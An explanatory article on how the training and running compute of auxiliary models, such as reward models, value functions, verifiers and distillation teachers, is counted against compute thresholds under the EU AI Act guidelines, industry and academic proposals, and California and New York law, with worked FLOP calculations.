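# Training compute of auxiliary models in frontier AI development

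## What an auxiliary model is and how its compute is measured

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

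That figure covers only the model that Meta released. Before a release, developers also train other models that the public rarely sees, such as one that sorts web pages or one that scores answers. These are auxiliary models, and the released model is the main model. Auxiliary models also use compute, and the definition of training compute does not specify whether that compute counts toward the main model's total.

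The choice of what to count in a model's training compute affects regulation, trend estimates and cost claims. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its provider extra duties. Researchers draw trend lines from public databases of training compute (Erben and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024), but these lines mean little unless every point counts the same things. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the widely quoted $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, from whose outputs V3 partly learned. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report that their own model cost under $450,000 for the final training run and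 about $40 million for the whole development.

### Where auxiliary models enter

Building a frontier model, one near the limit of what current systems can do, takes roughly five stages. In data preparation, the developer collects text, images and other material and discards much of it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens. This stage has traditionally used most of the compute. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a much smaller set of example answers. Erben and colleagues guess that for Llama 3.1 405B this added about 1% to the pretraining compute. In reinforcement learning, the model generates complete answers, or rollouts, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The stages after pretraining have grown since reasoning models arrived, and Erben and colleagues put their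 share at about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1. In the last stage, the developer releases the model to users.

A data-filtering classifier works at the first of these stages. It scores each document, for instance on how educational the text is, and the developer keeps the documents that score above some cut-off. Such classifiers tend to be small because they have to score every candidate document, and a web crawl holds billions.

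An encoder is a network that turns a picture or recording into vectors, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside text. Developers often train the encoder separately, then join it to the language model during or after pretraining. The encoder is then part of the product and runs whenever a user sends the main model a picture or recording.

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the rollouts, and its scores guide the main model's updates. In the classic method, the developer takes a language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms also need a value function, or critic, which is another network that predicts from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will receive. The critic is trained alongside the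 main model and has no use after training.

A generative verifier is a language model that does a similar job by writing out a check of an answer before it gives a verdict or a score, so each verdict takes more compute. Generative verifiers and reward models overlap. *Think Before You Score* (2026) calls its model a reward model, though the model writes a list of criteria and reasons through them before it scores an image. A developer can also do this job without training a model. Chen and colleagues used existing open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with written grading prompts as judges for Thomson. Such a judge adds no training compute, but running it still takes compute.

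A safety classifier labels prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless. It usually runs alongside the main model after release and blocks what it flags, so it does nearly all of its work after the main model's training ends.

### Counting operations

One way to measure compute is to work it out from the design of the model. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Running a model with N parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. With D for the number of tokens:

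- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- running compute ≈ 2 × N × D

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and for such a model N stands for the active parameters alone.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example for an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the finished model once over the same text would take a third of that, 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

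Compute estimates often add the results of both formulas. When the Allen Institute for AI tuned its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, each token took 6 FLOP per parameter to train the model and 2 FLOP per parameter to run through a frozen earlier copy of it. With about 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues calculate a total of 8 × 1.5 × 10^8 × 4.05 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The original training had taken about 80,000 times as much compute.

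The formulas are approximations that leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. That compute grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Frozen parameters, which training leaves unchanged, require a correction that matters more for auxiliary models. The error signal must pass back through them, but the software skips their updates, so Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for each one instead of 6. If the frozen part is at the front of the network, as an encoder is, the error signal doesn't need to reach it and the count drops to 2.

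### Counting chips and hours

The alternative starts from the machines:

- compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they reach only a share of that speed, called utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Chips run faster in less precise number formats, so the peak figure must be the one for the format in use. Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally in the total, whatever its format.

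To illustrate this method, the European Commission uses an image-generation model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation. This gives 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Some developers leave out utilisation, which makes their result an upper bound. *Piccolo* (2026) reports about 6,300 chip-hours for a campaign of 647 training attempts and multiplies them by a peak rate of 123 trillion FLOP per second to get 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which it calls an estimate at peak rate. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation (an assumption, for illustration), they performed 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

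The two methods mostly agree. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The choice of method matters more for auxiliary models, because a log of chip-hours covers everything that ran on the chips. If a reward model shared chips with the main model, the developer cannot use the log alone to separate their compute, but can do so by counting operations if it knows each model's parameters and tokens.

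A chip-hour count also omits any computation that ran elsewhere. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of how well reinforcement learning copes with faulty grading, reports 1,415 hours on machines with eight chips each, or about 11,300 chip-hours. This figure covers only the model in training and excludes the judges, which ran on other companies' servers or on local machines. Casper and colleagues think a developer can still make a reasonable estimate for a closed model on someone else's servers, using what it knows about the model and the market price of compute.

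### Training, running and base-model compute

An auxiliary model can involve up to three separate amounts of compute. Auxiliary training compute is used to update the auxiliary model's parameters. Auxiliary running compute is used to run the trained model inside the main model's pipeline, to score rollouts or filter documents. Base-model compute is used earlier, to pretrain the model that the auxiliary model starts from. Few developers train a reward model from scratch, and the pretraining was often done by another developer.

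The reward model in *Think Before You Score* illustrates the proportions. It is Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, tuned on eight chips with two passes over about 48,000 cases. The tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, so the right multiplier is 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The calculations below assume, for illustration, 2,000 tokens per case, ten million images to score later at 2,000 tokens each, and a pretraining run of 36 trillion tokens, the amount the European Commission lists for two much smaller language models.

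| Item | Sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary training | 4 × 9 × 10^9 × (48,000 × 2 × 2,000) | 7 × 10^18 |
| Auxiliary running | 2 × 9 × 10^9 × (10^7 × 2,000) | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Base-model compute | 6 × 9 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

On these assumptions, running the reward model takes about fifty times as much compute as training it, and pretraining the base model took more than five thousand times as much as running the reward model. The first ratio depends heavily on how many images are scored. A developer with only 200,000 images would use about as much compute for running as for training. Different assumptions are much less likely to eliminate the second gap, because pretraining runs are so large. Figures for "the compute of the reward model" can therefore differ by a factor of more than 250,000, depending on whether they refer to training, running or base model pretraining.

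When an auxiliary model's weights become part of the main model, as an encoder's do, its training compute is hard to call auxiliary because it produced parameters that ship with the product. Erben and colleagues would add the training compute of each part to the main total when a developer joins separately trained parts into one model. A developer may also make its reward model from a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) of the main model. The main model's total then already includes the checkpoint's pretraining compute, so adding it for the reward model would count it twice.

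### Why one auxiliary model can get several answers

Whether to count the compute is thus a separate question for each item, and the answers can reasonably differ. Training a reward model changes only the reward model's parameters. Running it produces the scores from which the main model learns, and those scores apply to the main model's rollouts at that point in its training. The base model may predate the project and have thousands of other users.

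Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute used to run a reward model, not to train it, if the model stays frozen while it scores. If two models train against each other and each one's progress depends on the other, they would count the training compute of both. Casper and colleagues would instead count all the compute a developer uses on a project, except the compute behind free, openly available resources that already existed. Under that principle, the compute used to train and run a reward model built on a downloaded base model would count, but the compute used to make the base model would not. Safety classifiers complicate the count because they run mostly after the main model's training is over. The European Union's rule explicitly mentions auxiliary models and excludes the compute used to train them.

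## The European Union's rule: auxiliary training is left out

A provider that trains a reward model may leave that training compute out of the total that EU law compares with 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission permits this in guidelines it published in July 2025. Neither the AI Act nor the first public draft of the guidelines includes this permission.

Under Article 51(2) of the Act, a model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk because it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider may argue in its notification that the model lacks such capabilities despite its compute, but according to the Commission's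 question-and-answer page, the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### From the recital to the exemption

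The Act does not list what to count, but it gives guidance in recital 111, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Under the recital, cumulative training compute includes the computation used for all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Examples include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. Developers train reward models to improve the main model before its release, so on a plain reading the recital covers that training.

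In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a draft interpretation of the recital, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft narrowed the recital to activities that are part of the model's training or feed directly into it. It treated pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of training, and synthetic data generation as feeding directly into it. It excluded research and small test runs before the main pretraining run, and methods that improve a finished model while people use it.

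The draft does not mention auxiliary models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with training a reward model on people's judgements. A provider could reasonably have counted the compute for this step as part of the method, or left it out because it was used to train a different model.

The final guidelines settled this point. In Annex A.1 the Commission first sets a general rule, that providers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It then lists examples of compute that they need not include. One is "compute used to train auxiliary model(s) such as value functions or reward models". Another is the training of parent models used in distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, usually larger. Providers may also leave out:

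- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it;
- repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory.

The Commission adds that the list may change as technology evolves.

A parenthesis extends the exemption to cases where the auxiliary model and the main model are the same. Taken literally, this conflicts with the Commission's general rule, because training such a model changes the main model's parameters, and the rule counts all compute that directly contributes to those changes. The parenthesis is probably meant to prevent double counting. If a provider has the main model grade its own answers, the main model's pretraining is already in the total and need not be added again as the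 training of a grader. A provider might also try to subtract whatever part of the main model's training taught it to grade. No example in the annex rules this out, but it is hard to reconcile with the general rule.

### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative amount used to train the model, which is the quantity in recital 111. The cumulative definition also applies when a provider is determining whether its model counts as one with systemic risk.

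The first definition applies to the lower thresholds in the guidelines. The main one is 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Even without an exemption, this narrower total would exclude the compute used to train a reward model, because that training updates a different set of parameters. The exemption therefore affects only the cumulative total.

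It could decide a case like this invented one. Suppose that pretraining a model took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private synthetic data for it took another 2 × 10^24. The provider also tuned a reward model from a downloaded base model whose pretraining had taken 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure from the earlier example of a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

| Total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly updates the main model | 7 × 10^24 |
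| Cumulative compute under the guidelines | 9 × 10^24 |
| Cumulative compute if auxiliary training counted, base model included | 1.09 × 10^25 |

Only the last total crosses the threshold, and the reward model's base model accounts for the difference. Tuning the reward model took 7 × 10^18 FLOP in the earlier illustration, less than a millionth of the threshold. For a small reward model, the exemption matters mainly because it also seems to cover the base model's pretraining. The annex isn't explicit about this, but it requires a provider that starts a main model from existing weights to count the compute used to produce those weights. By the same logic, a base model's pretraining would be part of the reward model's training compute.

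The rule on synthetic data is stricter. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. Compute used in a failed data-generation experiment does not count if the developer discards all the results.

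### Whether running a reward model counts

The exemption covers the training of auxiliary models, but the annex does not mention running them. Providers therefore have no direct guidance on whether to count the compute a reward model uses to score rollouts or a generative verifier uses to write out its checks.

Most of the evidence favours counting the compute used to produce the scores. The scores steer the main model's updates and so contribute to its capabilities, which brings this compute under the general rule. The Commission exempted only the "compute used to train" auxiliary models, when it could have exempted all compute spent on them. It also separates training from running elsewhere in the annex. When a larger model generates private training data for a smaller one, the provider may leave out the larger model's training but must count the forward passes that produced the data.

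The opposite reading has some support. The exemptions are examples, so others may exist. In the case of the 100 samples, something has to pick the best 10, but the Commission mentions only the compute used to generate the samples. A provider might also describe a verifier's work as evaluation, which is exempt, but this argument is weak because the exemption covers only purely diagnostic evaluation and a verifier's verdicts change the main model.

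The rule is better read as counting the compute used to run auxiliary models, though the Commission has not confirmed this. Counting it makes little difference for a small reward model. In the earlier illustration, scoring ten million images took 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.004% of the threshold. But if a generative verifier is as large as the main model and writes as many tokens about each rollout as the rollout contains, running it takes at least as much compute as generating the rollouts did.

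The Commission also does not define "auxiliary model", although it names value functions and reward models. A data-filtering classifier seems to qualify, since it is a separate model that helps to build the main one. If it does, its training is exempt, but running it over billions of documents raises the same unanswered question. An encoder probably does not qualify, because its weights become part of the main model.

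### The 30% margin

Providers may estimate their compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. In April, the AI Office had used a tighter margin, presuming approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission justifies the wider margin on the grounds that precise estimates are difficult to make, for instance before training has finished. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

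Close to the threshold, a 30% error can put a model's reported compute on the wrong side. If a provider reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure may be 10^25, and if it reports 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure may be slightly less than 10^25.

The 30% margin exists for uncertainty, and the reported figure must reflect the provider's best judgement. A provider that has measured a verifier's compute and believes that it counts cannot honestly leave it out, even if the figure would still fall within the margin. Leaving out an unclear item could easily have that result. If running a verifier made up 10% of the true total, for example, a figure that omitted it could still be within 30% of the truth.

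### Revisions up to October 2026

The annex of July 2025 appears to be the current text. The Commission committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience, court rulings or technical change require it, and reserved the right to amend or withdraw them. The Act separately provides for updates to the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

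LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the European Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. No result has come to light, and the Commission's question-and-answer page still gave the threshold as 10^25 in April 2026.

On 29 May 2026, the Council and the Parliament adopted a regulation amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on apps that create intimate images without consent, and relief for mid-sized companies. None of these changes concerns the compute threshold. The summary also dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July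 2026, exactly one year after the Commission's text, but this is probably an error in the year, not a new version.

A technical standard could settle the open questions, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, the European Parliament notes. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own.

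### The study behind the debate

It is unclear who asked for the exemption. The Commission credits a public consultation that ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, talks with member states, and a pool of experts that its Joint Research Centre assembled. It does not attribute the exemption to any of them. The study by Erben and colleagues came out of that expert pool and recommends something similar, so it is the closest thing to a published rationale, but it is an external study and does not state the Commission's position.

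Erben and colleagues would include by default all computation that directly contributes to updates of the released model's parameters. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state?

A yes to either brings the computation into the total.

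Their example for the second question is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, some 500 times less. The search did not update any parameters, but it produced training examples suited to the network at that moment, which would have been much less useful for training a different network. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, and the search counts. Without that question, nearly all of the compute in this loop would be left out of the total. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, with rollouts in place of the search.

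The study also proposes a cut-off: providers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the training compute, unless the authority asks for it. The number comes from measurement error, since estimates from chip-hours and from parameter counts differ by an average factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues would have providers report the geometric mean of the two estimates. This differs from each estimate by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, and they round the difference up to 20%. (Their annex calls for the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference here.) The cut-off therefore reflects how accurately anyone can measure compute, and a technique below it may still have a large effect on what the model can do. The Commission adopted neither the cut-off nor the double estimate.

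### Preference tuning on Tülu 405B

The study's main case of auxiliary models is the Allen Institute's Tülu 405B. The method behind its tuning on pairs of answers, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. Other models still help at several points, as Erben and colleagues describe:

1. The developer collects prompts.
2. A pool of external models answers them, and so does the model that the developer is about to tune.
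3. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores the answers for usefulness.
4. The developer combines some of the answers into pairs of useful and less useful ones.
5. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, calculates how probable it finds each answer.
6. The model in training does the same, and the developer updates it according to how its probabilities compare with those of the reference model.

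The steps up to the fourth produce material that another developer could use to train another model. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used in these steps, along with the compute used to train the external models. The last step counts because it updates the parameters.

The fifth step is hard to classify because it doesn't update anything and the developer can finish it before training begins. But its results are specific to this reference model and are no use for training another, so the study counts the compute. This accounts for the extra 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the earlier sum for Tülu 405B.

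The tuning took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, roughly 0.001% of the original training compute and far below the 20% cut-off, but the model's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 after ordinary fine-tuning to 61.2 after preference tuning. Erben and colleagues call the overall gain marginal, but they warn that such techniques can greatly strengthen particular capabilities, including some relevant to systemic risk. They would therefore let the authority demand an account of a technique regardless of how little compute it uses.

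The same project could have a different total under the guidelines, because the Commission considers whether the data is public, while Erben and colleagues consider whether other developers could reuse it. If the developer kept the answers private, it would have to count the forward passes that generated them, including those for answers that were not used in any pair.

| Item | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
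|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frozen reward model | Not mentioned | Exempt | Left out |
| Running it during training | Not mentioned | Unclear, probably counts | Counts |
| Training a value function | Not mentioned | Exempt | Arguably counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Counts, discarded samples included | Left out if reusable |
| Training a distillation parent | Not mentioned | Exempt | Left out if frozen |

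### Arguments for and against the exemption

The main argument for leaving out auxiliary training is that nobody can tell how much of it ends up in the main model. Erben and colleagues argue that even if every developer disclosed the full history of its auxiliary models, it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how the compute used to train an auxiliary model improves the data it produces for the main one. Even if someone measured the improvement, for example as a rise in benchmark scores, there would be no reliable way to convert it into a number of operations.

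This argument works well for a general-purpose grader that serves hundreds of projects. Counting its whole training toward each of them would be absurd, and any fraction would be arbitrary. The argument works less well for a reward model that a developer trains for one main model and then retires, because the developer could add the full amount to that model's total. The Act also doesn't require proof of contribution elsewhere, since it counts every operation of pretraining, whether or not the model learned anything from it.

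The second argument for leaving out auxiliary training is that auxiliary models can be reused. A frozen reward model can score another model's answers, much as a dataset can train another model, so its training is an investment in a tool. This holds for a reward model that the developer trains once, on general data. If the developer instead keeps retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts to keep pace with the main model, the training produces scores fitted to the main model's current state, and the study's second question gives some reason to count it. The guidelines treat both kinds of reward model alike.

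Another practical reason for the exemption is that it treats providers the same whether they build their own graders or pay another company to score answers. Erben and colleagues warn against rules that treat a company that makes synthetic data in-house differently from one that buys it, and the same concern applies to graders. Without the exemption, a provider that built its own grader would have to report the compute used to train it, while a provider that paid another company usually wouldn't know the figure.

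The guidelines exempt value functions by name, and this exemption is the hardest to defend. The study's rule is that mutually dependent models both count in full. Its example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them, so that each improves the other. A value function arguably fits that description, because it learns from the main model's rollouts and its predictions shape the main model's updates.

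A defender of the exemption could reply that a value function contributes less to the main model than the detector in an adversarial network does. The detector supplies the training signal, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward comes from elsewhere and the value function only helps the main model make better use of it. Some reinforcement learning algorithms don't use a value function at all. These differences support the reply, but they don't make a value function reusable, since it has learned to predict the rewards of one model at one stage of training. Training it can also take substantial compute, because a value function as large as the main model takes about as much compute to update on each token. The remaining arguments for the exemption are mostly convenience and the simplicity of a single rule for all auxiliary models.

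The exemption for distillation parents leaves a larger gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it in-house. The parent then generates private training data for a smaller model, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the smaller model takes 2 × 10^24. The provider releases only the smaller model and reports 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, although much of the model's capability may come from a parent trained with five times the threshold. Erben and colleagues warned that any definition of cumulative compute rewards designs that formally comply but defeat its purpose. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

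## Other counting rules: industry, academics, American law and Epoch AI's database

The EU's exemption for auxiliary training affects only the total that a provider compares with the EU's threshold. A developer that also operates in California or New York needs a second total under state law, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies and academics have proposed other counting rules, and Epoch AI has to apply some rule to every model in its database. The totals for a single project can differ by more than 60% depending on the rule.

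### The industry rule: a model is what a developer trained together

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one public set of guidelines for counting compute, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of May 2024. The Forum, an association of large AI companies, treats a system as a single model only if the developer trained it at least partly end to end, meaning that the error signal passed through the parts together and they adjusted to one another. If a developer joins separately trained models and trains the combination further, all the compute used for the parts counts toward one total. If the parts only work side by side, as in the Forum's example of a chat model with a separate safety filter, each has its own total.

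An encoder that trains together with the language model after they are joined therefore counts in full. The rule is less clear for a frozen encoder, which does not change while the language model learns to use its vectors. The Forum does not explain how much joint training "at least partially" requires.

The Forum does not mention reward models. A reward model passes a score to the main model's training, but no error signal travels back into it, so under this definition it is a separate model and its training does not count toward the total. The same applies to data-filtering classifiers and to teachers, the parent models in distillation. A critic's training could count or not, because some designs share layers between the critic and the main model and others don't.

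The Forum's rules, like the EU's, leave open whether to count the compute used to run a reward model. The Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". That reason does not apply to a reward model's scores, which directly shape the final model.

The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are minor operations inside the model, such as adding biases or normalising layers. A developer might use this allowance to leave out a small reward model, but two omissions of 3% each would exceed the limit.

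### The academic rule: count everything the developer spends

Casper and colleagues think that the Forum's definition would let developers keep large parts of their work hidden from regulators. Their own count of all the compute used on a project includes operations that the training did not strictly need, such as the many multiplications by zero when a method switches off random parts of a network. It also includes data curation, training teacher models, and versions that the developer tried and rejected. Both training and running auxiliary models count, except for work that only reduces risks to society.

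They argue that a threshold gives developers an incentive to report a low total. If the rule exempts some activity, a developer can lower its reported total by shifting compute into that activity and still end up with a model that is about as capable. The threshold then becomes a worse guide to risk.

Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million leaves out its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Learning from R1 reportedly improved V3 far more cheaply than fine-tuning without a teacher would have. DeepSeek did not publish R1's development costs, and Casper and colleagues conclude that V3's real cost was much higher than reported.

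The example does show that a narrow figure can mislead, though it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was trying to stay under a threshold. The size of the gap is also uncertain. DeepSeek built the R1 that it released in January 2025 from V3's own pretrained base, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count that pretraining twice. Erben and colleagues put the stages after pretraining at about 20% of R1's compute, which would add about a quarter to the compute of the shared base. (V3 came out a month before R1 and must have learned from an earlier version, for which the numbers may differ.)

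Casper and colleagues exempt free, open resources because tracing the compute behind a downloaded model or dataset is often impossible, and because anyone else could download it too. They still count paid resources, including queries to another company's model, and treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

This exception would let a developer publish its own half-finished components and leave their compute out of the total. The paper therefore suggests that regulators might still count components the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. A company that tunes a reward model from its own recently published base model might then have to count the base model's pretraining, while a competitor that downloaded the same base model would not. A company could still avoid counting a component by publishing it and waiting for that period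 to pass before starting the project.

The paper also proposes that developers file an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. A regulator could adopt this proposal without the others. For example, it could leave reward models out of the total but still require developers to list their compute in the report, which would show how large the exempt items are.

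### Objections to counting everything

There appears to be no published reply to the paper, but the other rules suggest several objections. One is double counting. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it to train ten small models, each of which takes another 2 × 10^24 (all invented figures). If every total includes the teacher, each small model has 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the ten add up to 5.2 × 10^26, although the company used only 7 × 10^25. This would make any industry-wide sum unreliable. It matters less for a threshold, because a regulator looks at each model separately and all ten did learn from the teacher. Even so, a small model that learned one narrow skill from the teacher would have nearly the same total as a model that copied it as closely as possible.

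Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also treat distillation as a loophole, but their correction does not require knowing the teacher's history. They recommend that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold. The natural way to apply this is to multiply the student's own compute by up to ten, which would give each small model in the example at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP. They acknowledge that such estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. Reward models are not among the techniques they examine.

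Another objection is the burden of tracking so much work. Developers can measure the compute fairly easily from logs of chip-hours, but assigning it to projects is harder. Casper and colleagues admit that grey areas are inevitable, for instance when basic research produces a method that a later model uses. A reward model that serves several products raises the same difficulty, and they would ask the developer to justify its choice in the itemised report. A developer also wants to know before training whether a law will apply. It can forecast the main run's compute from the planned parameters and tokens, but not how many attempts will fail.

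The most serious objection is that some of this compute has little to do with capability. Compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, which relate the compute used to train a model to its performance. If one developer fails five times before it succeeds and another succeeds at once, their models may be equally capable, yet the first developer would report far more compute. This is a good reason to leave out discarded versions, but not reward models and teachers, which developers train to improve the main model. Leaving out a teacher also weakens the link between compute and capability, because the student is more capable than one would expect from its own compute.

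Pistillo and Villalobos try to measure that link for fine-tuning. They find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the initial training compute, and they recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15%. They wrote this for a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A cut-off based on typical effects would miss cases like the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, which raised benchmark scores with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

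The loophole argument is therefore convincing for large items that a developer builds for one main model, most clearly teacher models, but it does not justify counting every operation a project used.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require frontier model developers to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents, and place further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

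*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute count "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same wording.

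Neither statute addresses auxiliary models. On a narrow reading, only operations that trained the foundation model itself count, which excludes training a reward model because that changes different parameters. On a broader reading, "shall include" sets a minimum, so other operations could also count.

The wording covers some auxiliary compute more clearly than the rest. Reinforcement learning needs scores, so the compute used to run a reward model plausibly counts as computing for reinforcement learning. The case for counting the reward model's earlier training is weaker, because that training modifies a different model. An encoder becomes part of the foundation model, so its training probably counts, either as part of the original run or as a material modification. Compute for data-filtering classifiers probably doesn't count, because they are used before the original run, and neither does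 compute for a separate safety classifier, which doesn't modify the foundation model.

New York's original RAISE Act covered any model that a developer derived from a frontier model by distillation, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. For other models, it required more than $100 million in compute costs as well as 10^26 operations. The amendment removed both the distillation rule and the cost requirement. Since the legislature dropped an explicit rule on distillation, it is unlikely to have meant the remaining text to include a teacher model's compute.

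The statutes are stricter than Casper and colleagues about downloaded base models. If a company fine-tunes an open model, the original training run counts toward the new model's total, whoever paid for it. The company may still be exempt from the statutes' duties, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

An auxiliary model could itself be a frontier model. If a developer tunes a generative verifier from a main model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the original run also counts toward the verifier's total and puts it above the threshold. A reward model that outputs a single number would not meet the requirement of general output, but a verifier that writes text is harder to classify. A developer that keeps the verifier in-house doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty arises when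 a third party gets access. Large developers must still address internal use of frontier models in their published safety frameworks. To avoid duplication, the Frontier Model Forum would have developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months.

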